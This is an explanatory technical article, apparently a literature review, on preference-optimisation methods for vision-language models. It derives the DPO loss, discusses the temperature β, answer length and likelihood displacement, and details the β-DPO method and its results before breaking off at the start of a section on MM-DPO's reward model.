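# DPO variants for vision-language models that adjust the loss by reward margin or length: β-DPO, MM-DPO, SimPO and MPO

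## Standard DPO on vision-language models and what its temperature controls

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one answer as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to steer the language model towards answers that score well. DPO uses a single loss function and no separate reward model. The paper tested it on text models of up to six billion parameters, and developers have since applied it to models that also take images or video.

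The later methods β-DPO, MM-DPO, SimPO and MPO still train on such pairs but change DPO's loss. Standard DPO is also the baseline for judging them. If a variant improves a model, standard DPO on the same pairs might have improved it as much. A variant that beats DPO on text may not do so when the prompt includes an image.

### The model, the pair and the picture

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images or video as well as text. Many papers call it a multimodal large language model. It usually has three parts: a vision encoder, a projector and a language decoder (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *HII-DPO*). The encoder turns the image into vectors, the projector maps them into the space the language model uses for word vectors, and the decoder writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

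*Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference*, a survey by Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), divides training into three phases. Pre-training, mostly on images with captions, connects the visual side of the model to the language side. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then teaches the model to reproduce given answers token by token; the SFT loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to those answers. The last phase, which includes DPO, trains on preferences. It needs only a judgement that one answer is better than another, whereas SFT needs a good answer to each question. Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025), in *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization*, consider preference training mainly useful when several answers are valid but some are better than others.

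A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one chosen and one rejected. For example, a prompt might combine the question "What can you see in this kitchen?" with a photograph that shows a wooden counter, a kettle and a window, but no sink. The chosen answer is "A wooden counter with a kettle on it, below a window." The rejected answer is "A wooden counter with a kettle on it, next to the sink."

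This mistake is typical. Yang and colleagues masked objects out of photographs and asked VLMs to describe the results. The models still named sinks in kitchens and trains on railways, because those words often appear together in the training text. The team kept an image if a model named the missing object in at least five of ten sampled descriptions, and built pairs from these images. The two answers in each pair start the same way and then differ in one sentence, and the team used an object detector to check that the rejected sentence names something absent. Other data sets rely on people. The collections that Yu and colleagues list range from 1,400 hand-corrected answers to 3.25 million pairs from an automatic pipeline.

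### From a reward to a loss

Let $x$ be the question, $v$ the image and $y$ an answer. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x,v)$ is the probability it assigns to $y$ given $x$ and $v$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the SFT model from which training starts. We assume that a reward function $r(x,v,y)$ scores the quality of each answer, but we can't observe it directly. Rafailov and colleagues worked only with text prompts, but adding $v$ doesn't change their algebra.

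The first step is the objective that reinforcement learning from human feedback already used:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,v)}\big[r(x,v,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,v)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,v)\big)$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over answers sampled from the policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over those same answers; it is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The temperature $\beta$, a positive number, sets the strength of the KL penalty. It is unrelated to the temperature that controls randomness when a model generates text. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A learned reward is accurate only near the kind of answers it was fitted on, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

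The second step solves this problem exactly. Write out the KL term, divide by $-\beta$, and the task becomes to minimise the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})-r/\beta$. That expression is itself a KL divergence, between $\pi$ and a reweighted copy of the reference model, minus a constant that does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions coincide. The optimum is therefore the reweighted copy:

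$$\pi^*(y\mid x,v)=\frac{1}{Z(x,v)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,v)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,v,y)\Big)$$

Here $Z(x,v)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,v)\exp(r(x,v,y)/\beta)$ over every possible answer, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Estimating that sum is expensive, which is why the closed form was of little practical use before. But it can be turned round to give the reward in terms of the policy:

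$$r(x,v,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x,v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,v)}+\beta\log Z(x,v)$$

The third step brings in the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired choices, makes the probability of preferring one answer depend only on the difference of the two rewards. With $y_w$ for the chosen answer, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ for the logistic function, that probability is $\sigma\big(r(x,v,y_w)-r(x,v,y_l)\big)$. Now substitute the expression for the reward. Both answers belong to the same question and the same image, so the awkward term $\beta\log Z(x,v)$ appears twice and cancels. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ where the optimum $\pi^*$ stood, and define the log-ratio gap

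$$m=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x,v)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x,v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x,v)}$$

The DPO loss is then the negative log-likelihood of the recorded preferences, averaged over all pairs. For one pair it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta m)$$

The quantity $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for a single answer is its implicit reward, and $\beta m$ is the implicit reward margin between the two answers.

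The image enters the loss only as a condition, and it is the same image in all four probabilities. No term compares the right image with a wrong one. If the wording reveals which answer was rejected, the loss can fall without the model using the image any better.

In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small VLM, on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once with every image removed. On MMHal-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to questions about images, the version trained without images scored about as well as the version trained with them, or slightly better. This is only one model and one benchmark, but it suggests that DPO had not taught the model to check its answers against the image.

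Their main results for standard DPO are uneven too. Bunny's score on MMHal-Bench rose from 2.11 to 2.28 out of six, but the share of its image descriptions that named absent objects also rose, from 43.0% to 44.3% on Object HalBench. The larger LLaVA-v1.5-7B showed the opposite pattern. Its share of descriptions with absent objects fell from 54.7% to 49.0%, but its MMHal-Bench score fell from 2.19 to 2.14 and its hallucination rate on that benchmark rose from 0.57 to 0.65. Standard DPO can therefore make a VLM worse on some measures, and a variant that beats it may still improve little on the original model.

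### How much each pair counts

Training follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the parameters alters the loss fastest. Differentiating $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$ gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,v)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x,v)\Big]$$

A training step moves against this gradient. The bracket is the direction that raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$, weights the pair. The reference model is frozen, so it contributes nothing to the bracket and affects the gradient only through $m$ in the weight.

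At the first step the policy and the reference model are identical, so every pair has $m=0$, a loss of $\log 2\approx 0.693$ and a weight of $\beta/2$. As $m$ becomes positive during training, the weight shrinks towards zero and the pair contributes less to the update. If $m$ becomes negative, meaning that the implicit rewards rank the answers in the opposite order to the label, the weight grows towards $\beta$. A mislabelled pair therefore keeps affecting the update for as long as the model ranks its answers correctly, but its weight never exceeds $\beta$.

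Rafailov and colleagues found that this weighting matters in practice. They compared DPO with a simpler method that raises the probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones without it. On summarisation, the simpler method repeated the word "when" dozens of times, which they attributed to lowering probabilities without any constraint.

Two misprints of these formulas appear in the literature. The appendix of the original DPO paper reverses the argument of $\sigma$ in the gradient (the main text has it right), and the overview by Nguyen and colleagues omits the second logarithm in the loss.

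### The two roles of β

In the derivation, β first appears as the strength of the pull towards the reference model. If one answer's reward is 1 higher than another's, the odds of the first over the second are $e^{1/\beta}$ times as high under the closed-form optimal policy as under the reference model. A small β therefore lets a modest difference in reward reverse the reference model's ranking of the two answers, while a large β keeps the policy close to the reference model.

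In the finished loss, β scales the gap $m$ to give the logit $\beta m$, the input to the logistic function. It therefore determines how large the gap must be before a pair counts as learnt. If a pair counts as learnt when the implied preference for the chosen answer, $\sigma(\beta m)$, reaches 95%, the gap must be about $2.94/\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues used the β values in the table in their experiments, and the other two columns are calculated from them.

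| β | Factor on the odds for a reward lead of 1 | Gap $m$ at which the implied preference reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 485 million | 58.9 |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 | 29.4 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

In the ideal case, the columns describe the same policy. If judges preferred the chosen answer 95% of the time, and the data included enough repeated judgements to show it, the loss would reach its minimum at the gap in the last column, which would also be the optimal distance from the reference model.

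In practice, most preference pairs carry a single label, and for a single label $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$ keeps falling as $m$ grows, so it has no minimum at any finite gap. The DPO loss also has no separate KL term to pull the policy back if it moves far from the reference model. Instead, the shrinking gradient weight on each pair and the decision to stop training keep the policy close. The first role of β therefore concerns an optimum that training may never reach, while the second affects every training step.

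The difference matters when β is not constant. A single β for the whole data set corresponds to a single penalised objective. If β varies from pair to pair, an answer that occurs in two pairs can have two different implicit rewards, so the derivation above no longer applies. β still scales the logit, and a method that varies β in this way has to be justified by that scaling and by its experiments.

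*β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) follows the usual description of low β values as giving aggressive updates and high values as giving conservative ones. A low β is aggressive because the weight shrinks more slowly as the gap grows, even though it starts smaller, at $\beta/2$. At a gap of 30, a pair trained with $\beta=0.1$ still has about a tenth of its starting weight, while with $\beta=1$ the weight is practically zero. Rafailov and colleagues used RMSprop, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so a constant factor common to all pairs largely cancels. It does not cancel when some pairs have a higher β than others, and for a pair with a given positive gap the weight first rises and then falls as β grows.

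A common choice for β is 0.1. Rafailov and colleagues used it as their default, but changed it to 0.5 for summarisation, where they noted that they had not meaningfully tuned it. Wang and colleagues also used 0.1 for their VLMs. On text models, Wu and colleagues found that the best value depends on how far apart the two answers in a pair are. So when a variant outperforms DPO run at a single value of β, tuning β for the DPO baseline might narrow the gap.

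### Why answer length matters

A language model assigns a probability to each token given everything before it, and the probability of a whole answer is the product. Its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,v)=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,v,y_{<t})$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ denotes the tokens before it. The log-ratio gap $m$ combines such sums without correcting for the number of terms in each.

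Summing over tokens does no harm at the start of training, since the reference model's sum cancels the policy's and $m$ is zero for answers of any length. It becomes a problem as the policy changes. If training raises the log-probability of every token in the chosen answer by 0.05 and leaves the rejected answer unchanged, a chosen answer of 20 tokens yields a gap of 1, and one of 200 tokens yields a gap of 10. With $\beta=0.1$, the weight of the short pair falls from 0.050 to 0.048, while that of the long pair falls to 0.027. The long pair therefore has much less influence on further training, even though the change per token is the same in both. The same happens when each token of a long rejected answer loses a little log-probability.

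Answer lengths vary widely in VLM data. A question about whether there is a dog in the picture can have a one-word answer, while a description can fill a paragraph. Pairs for mathematics or science may mix chain-of-thought answers, which write out the reasoning before the result, with answers that give only the result. When lengths differ by a factor of a hundred, a fixed β has quite different effects on different pairs. A long chosen answer also has more tokens whose probabilities the optimiser can raise slightly, which makes it easy to widen the reward gap between the chosen and rejected answers. Whether models trained with DPO then write longer answers has to be tested empirically.

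### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

The loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. It falls when the chosen answer becomes more probable, but also when both answers become less probable, as long as the log-probability of the rejected one drops further. In the kitchen example, if training moves the log-probability of the chosen answer from −20 to −23 and that of the rejected answer from −22 to −37, the gap $m$ is 12. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.26, which looks like success on a training curve even though the model is now one-twentieth as likely as before to give the correct description.

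Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. The lost probability must go to other answers. They call the displacement benign if those answers are as good as the chosen one, such as paraphrases of it, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Displacement occurred even when they trained three text models with DPO on a single prompt whose two answers were one token each. The probability of the preferred token fell in every run, by 0.21 to 0.96. When they trained OLMo-1B, the smallest of the three, to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was one of the tokens that gained probability.

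In a larger experiment, the team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on a safety benchmark instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability shifted from the preferred refusals to compliant responses.

They argue that the more similar the two answers are in the model's internal representation, the more training to lower the rejected answer's probability also lowers the chosen answer's. They measure this similarity with a score computed from hidden embeddings, the vectors that the model produces at each token position. If $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the sums of those vectors over the chosen and the rejected answer, the score is $\langle s_w,s_l\rangle-\lVert s_w\rVert^2$, and a higher value means a more similar pair. Filtering out high-scoring pairs prevented the loss of refusals. Adding an SFT term on the chosen answer, a common remedy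 that MPO also uses, helped less than filtering.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a somewhat different account. In its experiments, one gradient step on one isolated pair raised the probability of the chosen answer, lowered that of the rejected answer, and hardly changed those of unrelated answers, as the formula suggests. But it also raised the probability of answers close in meaning to the chosen one. With many pairs in the training set, these side effects interact, and the paper suggests that this may be why the probabilities fall. It cannot be the only reason, because Razin and colleagues saw the fall with a single prompt. The two findings are compatible because a probability can rise after the first step and still fall over a full training run.

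The fall in the probability of chosen answers seems to persist during training and extend beyond the training set. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-probability of both chosen and rejected answers also declines on test data. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked individual chosen answers over four passes through the data. Of those whose probability fell in the first pass, 99.63% fell again in each of the next three. This figure comes from one experimental setting, but it gives no reason to expect longer training to reverse the fall.

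All of that evidence is from text, but Wang and colleagues found that the probability of chosen answers often decreases in VLMs too. To counter this, they add a loss term, $-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x,v)}-\delta\big)$, which depends only on the chosen answer and grows as its implicit reward falls below an anchor value $\delta$, zero by default. Their full method, mDPO, raised Bunny's MMHal-Bench score to 2.96, compared with 2.28 for DPO. mDPO also adds a comparison between the original image and a degraded copy, so the gain over DPO cannot be attributed to the anchor alone.

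VLMs may be especially prone to displacement. Pairs built to reduce hallucination often differ by a single object or sentence, like the two descriptions of the kitchen. The opening words that the answers share contribute equally to both sides of $m$ and cancel exactly, so the update acts on the few words where they differ. Such pairs show precisely what was wrong with the rejected answer, but they may also be the near-identical kind that Razin and colleagues found most prone to displacement. This link is inferred from their text experiments.

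### The benchmarks

Experiments on the four variants use many of the same tests. Small differences in score can be noise, particularly when another model does the grading.

- MathVista poses mathematical problems that depend on a figure, chart or diagram.
- M3CoT has multiple-choice questions, in science, mathematics and common sense, that take several steps of reasoning over an image.
- MMMU is a set of 11,500 questions from academic sources across many subjects, with charts, maps and other figures.
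- POPE asks yes-or-no questions about whether a named object is in the picture.
- MMHal-Bench uses open questions in eight categories, and GPT-4 gives each answer a score from zero to six and judges whether it contains a hallucination.
- Object HalBench has the model describe images and counts the objects it mentions that are not there, both per answer and per object mentioned; lower is better.
- LLaVA-Wild, short for LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild), has open questions about a small and varied collection of images, with a language model as the grader.
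- WildVision draws on questions that real users put to VLMs, and a judge model compares the answers with those of another system.

The variants still learn from preference pairs, but each changes part of the loss. β-DPO adjusts β for each batch of pairs, and MM-DPO adjusts it for each pair. SimPO removes the reference model, defines the reward as the average log-probability per token, and requires the chosen answer's reward to exceed the rejected answer's by a fixed target margin γ. MPO keeps the DPO loss and adds two terms, one for the quality of each answer on its own and one, similar to SFT, for the chosen answer.

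## β-DPO: setting the temperature for each batch

Wu and colleagues argue that the best β depends on the gap between the two answers in a pair. If so, no single β is right for a data set that mixes close and distant pairs. Their method, β-DPO, recalculates β for each batch, the group of pairs that the model processes before an update, and leaves out some unusual pairs. They published it at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference, and all their experiments used text models.

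### The experiment behind the method

Wu and colleagues trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of open text models, with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. They used Anthropic HH, a collection of about 170,000 dialogues between people and an automated assistant. Each dialogue ends in two answers, one of which a human annotator preferred. They treat these as low-gap pairs, reasoning that both answers come from the same model and are probably similar.

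The high-gap set kept the same prompts and chosen answers but replaced each rejected answer with one written by Pythia-2.8B after SFT. A third set took half its pairs from each of the other two sets. Each model made one pass through its data in batches of 64 pairs, and training was repeated at several values of β. For each test prompt, GPT-4 then picked the more helpful of two answers, the trained model's and the one annotators had preferred. The win rate is the share of prompts on which GPT-4 picked the trained model's answer.

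Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate of Pythia-1.4B from about 42% to 33% with low-gap pairs, but a larger β tended to help with high-gap pairs. The team argues that low-gap pairs contain fine distinctions that justify a large change to the model, while high-gap pairs are easy to tell apart and a low β leads the model to overfit to them. Results on the mixed set followed neither pattern cleanly.

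### From the gap to a value of β

To act on this during training, the method needs a running measure of the gap. Wu and colleagues use the implicit reward margin, calculated with a fixed base value $\beta_0$, usually 0.1. They call it the individual reward discrepancy. For pair $i$ with log-ratio gap $m_i$, it is

$$M_i=\beta_0 m_i$$

DPO computes $m_i$ anyway, so the measure adds almost no cost. The simplest rule gives each pair its own β:

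$$\beta_i=\big[1+\alpha(M_i-M_0)\big]\beta_0$$

Here $M_0$ is a reference level and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly β reacts. With $\alpha=0$ the rule reduces to standard DPO. Because the per-pair version proved unstable, the team replaced $M_i$ with the batch average $\bar M$:

$$\beta_{\text{batch}}=\big[1+\alpha(\bar M-M_0)\big]\beta_0$$

The reference level $M_0$ is a moving average of the margins in past batches, updated as $M_0\leftarrow\mu M_0+(1-\mu)\bar M$ with $\mu=0.9$. It rises as training widens the margins, so β depends on how a batch's margins compare with those of recent batches and very little on how far training has gone.

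Suppose $\beta_0=0.1$, $\alpha=0.6$ and $M_0=0.5$. A batch with an average margin of 0.8 gets

$$\beta_{\text{batch}}=[1+0.6\times(0.8-0.5)]\times0.1=0.118$$

The published algorithm updates $M_0$ before it calculates β. If $M_0$ were 0.5 before that update, it would move to 0.53 and β would be 0.116.

The next table applies the same settings to other batches. Each weight is $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ for a pair whose margin $m$ equals the batch average, with β treated as a constant within the step.

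| Average margin $\bar M$ | β for the batch | Weight if β stayed at 0.1 | Weight with the batch's β |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −0.020 | 0.082 | −0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.082 | 0.045 | 0.038 |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 0.8 | 0.118 | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| 3.0 | 0.250 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |

The middle rows show that a low β does not always mean an aggressive update. The batch with an average margin of 0.2 gets a lower β and therefore a smaller weight than under standard DPO, while the batch at 0.8 gets a slightly larger weight. Raising β reduces a pair's weight only once $\beta m$ exceeds about 1.28. A low β does set a more distant target, because a 95% implied preference requires a gap of 36 with $\beta=0.082$ and 25 with $\beta=0.118$. But in a single pass through the data, each pair contributes to at most one update, so the model doesn't train on that pair again to get closer to the target.

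*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, a paper from August 2026, notes this multiplying role of β across the DPO family. Its main exception is IPO, a variant with a squared-error loss, where lowering β enlarges the update. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) object in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* that β-DPO therefore gives low gradient weight to the pairs that confuse the model most.

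### When β reaches zero

The first row of the table shows a more serious problem. β falls to zero when the batch average is $1/\alpha$ below $M_0$, which with these settings means an average of −1.17. The model then learns nothing from the batch. If the average is lower still, β is negative, and the update raises the probability of the rejected answers and lowers that of the chosen ones. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, criticises the linear rule for this instability.

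An average over dozens of pairs will rarely fall so low, but one of the paper's own tests suggests that the printed formula is incomplete. Wu and colleagues held $M_0$ constant at values from 0 to 10. The win rates ranged from about 53% to 57% with no clear trend, compared with 57.07% for the moving average. Every margin is zero at the first step, so with $M_0=10$ and $\alpha=0.6$ the formula gives $\beta=-0.5$. Training would then favour the rejected answers from the start, yet this setting reached a win rate of about 56.8%. The experiments probably used either a very small α or a lower limit on β that the published equations omit.

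In ordinary batches β varies much less. If the margins of individual pairs have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 51 randomly drawn pairs has a standard deviation of 0.14, so with $\alpha=0.6$ β typically varies by about 8% around its base value. The variation grows if the software averages over a micro-batch, the smaller group of pairs that one processor handles at a time. With four pairs per micro-batch, β would vary by about 30%. Lee and colleagues object to this dependence on micro-batch size, which is unrelated to data quality.

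### Filtering the batch

The second part of β-DPO removes pairs with unusual margins. Wu and colleagues found long tails in the distribution of $M_i$ on the HH training data. They interpret a very large positive margin as a sign that the model has little left to learn from the pair, and a large negative one as a sign of a possible labelling error. Either could distort the batch average that determines β.

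Each pair gets a score from a normal distribution centred on $M_0$:

$$p(M_i)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,s}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(M_i-M_0)^2}{2s^2}\Big)$$

The standard deviation $s$ is also a moving average. The algorithm then draws 80% of the batch at random, without replacement, using these scores as weights, so it keeps about 51 of 64 pairs. A pair two standard deviations from $M_0$ has 14% of the weight of a pair at $M_0$, and a pair three standard deviations away has about 1%. The draw therefore usually drops outliers, but it can keep them, and it also discards some ordinary pairs because it always removes 20% of the batch.

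In slides on the method, Wu and colleagues say that the filter is not new but makes training more stable. The best amount of filtering seems to depend on the model. In the main text of the paper, they describe β-DPO as insensitive to the filtering ratio, but in an appendix they report that the best ratio is 0.3 for the 2.8B model and 0.5 for the 410M model. They conclude there that smaller models need stricter filtering, which makes sense only if the ratio in the appendix is the share of pairs removed, not the share kept, as in the main text.

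### Results against DPO

The main comparison used the original HH pairs, without the synthetic answers. Besides DPO and full β-DPO, Wu and colleagues trained versions with only one of the two components. The table gives GPT-4 win rates for the smallest and largest models.

| Method | Pythia-410M | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.19% | 51.51% |
| Batch-level β only | 27.15% | 55.19% |
| Filtering only, β fixed at 0.1 | 29.03% | 53.42% |
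| β-DPO (both) | 30.18% | 57.07% |

β-DPO gained 4.0 percentage points over DPO on the smaller model and 5.6 on the larger. The paper's claim of improvements above 10% refers to relative gains.

Filtering, which does not require β to vary, contributed more than the changing β for the 410M and 1.4B models, but less for the 2.8B model. The 1.4B model's win rate rose from 42.78% with DPO to 43.51% with the batch-level β, and to 48.67% with the filter added. The first gain is less than one point, which is hard to distinguish from noise. If each win rate came from 1,000 independent prompts, the difference between two of them would have a standard error of about two points.

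The team also tested summarisation on Reddit posts, comparing each method's summaries with human-preferred ones. β-DPO was the only method whose win rate stayed above 50% at every sampling temperature tested. At a sampling temperature of 1.0, they report win rates of 54% for β-DPO and 25% for DPO. Filtering mattered more here than in dialogue, which they attribute to noisier data.

The β-DPO paper evaluates larger models on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers to open-ended instructions with those of a reference system. The benchmark reports a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which corrects for judges' preference for longer answers. On Llama-3-Instruct 8B, β-DPO raised the length-controlled rate from 40.44% to 43.38% and the raw rate from 37.38% to 38.21%. On Mistral-Instruct 7B, the length-controlled rate rose from 20.98% to 23.56%, but the raw rate fell from 21.60%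 to 20.42%. The paper nevertheless describes the improvements as consistent. Adding the batch rule to SimPO raised all four corresponding scores by 1.2 to 2.0 points.

### One β per batch or one per pair

Wu and colleagues found that setting β for a whole batch worked better than setting it for each pair, even though the best β may depend on the pair. They compared both rules with standard DPO on mixtures of high-gap and low-gap pairs in different proportions.

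| Method | 10% high-gap pairs | 40% high-gap pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.17% | 29.15% |
| β set per pair | 49.18% | 16.82% |
| β set per batch | 57.68% | 34.92% |

The batch rule also beat DPO at intermediate mixtures. It scored 56.15% against DPO's 50.56% with 20% high-gap pairs, and 51.25% against 47.95% with 30%. The per-pair rule fell below DPO at both the lowest and highest shares of high-gap pairs, and by more than 12 points where they were common.

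β-DPO argues that setting β for each pair magnifies outliers. Margins were more widely spread after training with per-pair values than with the batch rule. The formula could cause this through a feedback loop. A pair with a sufficiently negative margin gets a negative β, so the update pushes its margin further down, and pairs like it get an even more negative β later in training. A lower limit on β would break this loop.

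To test whether the implicit margin is the problem, an appendix takes $M_i$ from an external reward model instead. The test uses Llama-3-Instruct 8B with the SimPO loss. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for two reward models, PairRM and ArmoRM.

| Method | PairRM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO, fixed β | 44.70% | 53.70% |
| β set per pair | 43.84% | 49.05% |
| β set per batch | 45.65% | 54.86% |

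The batch rule gained about one point with either reward model, while the per-pair rule lost 0.9 points with one and 4.7 with the other. A better measure of the gap did not make per-pair adjustment helpful, at least with this linear formula.

These results support the batch rule as a practical recipe but leave its rationale in doubt. Nearly all randomly drawn batches contain a similar mixture of close and distant pairs, so they have similar averages and receive similar values of β. Within each batch, easy and difficult pairs share one value. Rho makes the same criticism, describing the batch value as a compromise between pairs with different margins. The version that follows the premise most directly performed worse than a fixed β in all four comparisons above.

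### Does a large gap mark a poor pair?

The evidence for this premise comes mainly from comparing the low-gap and high-gap sets, which differ in more than the size of the gap. In the high-gap set, every chosen answer comes from the HH data and every rejected answer comes from Pythia-2.8B, so a model can learn to tell them apart by style without learning much about what makes an answer helpful. The labels also differ, because people compared the answers in the original pairs, whereas the Pythia answer in each high-gap pair is only assumed to be worse.

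A third difference is that the rejected high-gap answers came from a model of the same size and type as the one being trained, Pythia-2.8B, which starts from its own SFT version. Lowering the probability of these answers moves the model away from answers it was likely to give. A low β might do harm in that case, whatever the difference in quality. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could sample many answers from one model, have people rate them, and build both low-gap and high-gap pairs from that pool.

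The experiment also varied how the pairs were built, which is not what $M_i$ measures. $M_i$ measures how far the model has already separated the two answers, so it starts at zero however different they are. Because $m_i$ also depends on answer length, a batch with many long answers can receive a higher β for reasons unrelated to quality. This effect could be considerable on VLM data.

Small margins are ambiguous too. Wu and colleagues describe low-gap pairs as high-quality and informative, but dropping the 20% of pairs with the largest gradients improved performance more than two other gradient-based filters did. They note that the dropped pairs have the smallest discrepancies and are especially likely to have swapped labels. A low batch average may therefore come from subtle, useful pairs or from wrong labels, and the rule lowers β in both cases.

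Lee and colleagues tested the direction of the rule more directly. They trained Gemma-2-2B, a small text model, on the HH data with DPO and estimated, for each pair, whether a slightly higher or lower β during training would separate the two answers better. The pairs that a higher β would separate better had smaller implicit margins on average. Their method, ε-DPO, raises β for such pairs, whereas β-DPO would lower it. They also examined individual examples and concluded that the implicit margin does not always reflect the quality of a pair. Their estimate is also indirect, because it relies on an approximation to models trained at nearby values of β. MM-DPO treats a large margin from a reward model as a sign that a pair is reliable.

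### Later tests and vision-language models

β-DPO has performed well in an independent comparison on text. Rho trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts with DPO, IPO, β-DPO and a new method, MADPO, which weights each pair by the margin from a separate reward model. A language model judged summaries of 1,000 held-out posts twice, with the order reversed, and a win counted only if both verdicts agreed. The net win rate is the share of wins minus the share of losses. MADPO's was between 30.9% and 35.0% against DPO, but only between 2.2% and 11.3% against β-DPO, depending on the sampling temperature.

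β-DPO was therefore probably well ahead of DPO, although these are comparisons with a third method. The DPO baseline was not simply left at a default, since Rho chose the best of three β values for every method. β-DPO did have additional settings to tune. One detail limits the result as a replication: Rho's version of the formula uses the log-ratio gap without the factor $\beta_0$. With $\beta_0=0.1$ and the same α, β would react ten times as strongly as in the original.

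Lee and colleagues also report a higher length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score for ε-DPO than for β-DPO on Llama-3-Instruct (46.4% against 43.4%). They took the β-DPO figure from the original paper rather than retraining the model, so some of the difference could come from different training set-ups.

No published work appears to test β-DPO on a VLM. The original results date from 2024 and cover text models of at most eight billion parameters, with the most detailed ablations on Pythia models of 2.8 billion or fewer. These results cannot show whether the batch rule would reduce hallucinated objects or make a model rely more on the image.

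The closest relative for VLMs is *DA-DPO* (2026), a difficulty-aware form of DPO for reducing hallucinations. Both are based on the idea that pairs of different difficulty need different treatment, but they are separate methods, so results for DA-DPO don't show how well β-DPO works. The comparison with standard DPO in the paper also shows how the choice of β can favour a new method. *DA-DPO* uses $\beta=0.2$ for the new method because that value performed best, but $\beta=0.1$ for standard DPO because earlier papers used it.

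## MM-DPO: setting the temperature for each pair with a reward model

β-DPO uses the policy's own probabilities to estimate how far apart two answers are, then sets one β for the whole batch. MM-DPO takes the estimate from a separate reward model trained on human rankings and sets β for each pair. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MM-RLHF*, introduced the method together with the reward model and a new data set, all designed for VLMs.

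### A data set with many close pairs

The data set, also called MM-RLHF, was drawn from more than 10 million queries in existing collections. The team grouped the images into 100 clusters by similarity, sampled from the clusters, and kept 29,997 queries. Of these, 23,763 are about images, 4,235 are about videos and 1,999 test safety. Four large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered the image and safety queries, and three answered the video queries.

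More than 50 annotators then spent two months scoring the answers for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, ranking them, and explaining the rankings in writing. If several answers were equally poor, the annotators wrote a correct one, and if several were equally good, they added a deliberate error to one. The rankings produced more than 120,000 preference pairs.

According to Zhang and colleagues, many other methods for VLMs concentrate on the hardest pairs. MM-DPO instead uses every pair of answers to a query that differ in rank. Four answers without ties give six pairs, three of which are neighbours in the ranking. Standard DPO applies the same β to the third-best and fourth-best answers as to the best and worst. Zhang and colleagues consider pairs with a large quality difference more reliable and more informative, and want them to influence training more.

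### The reward model

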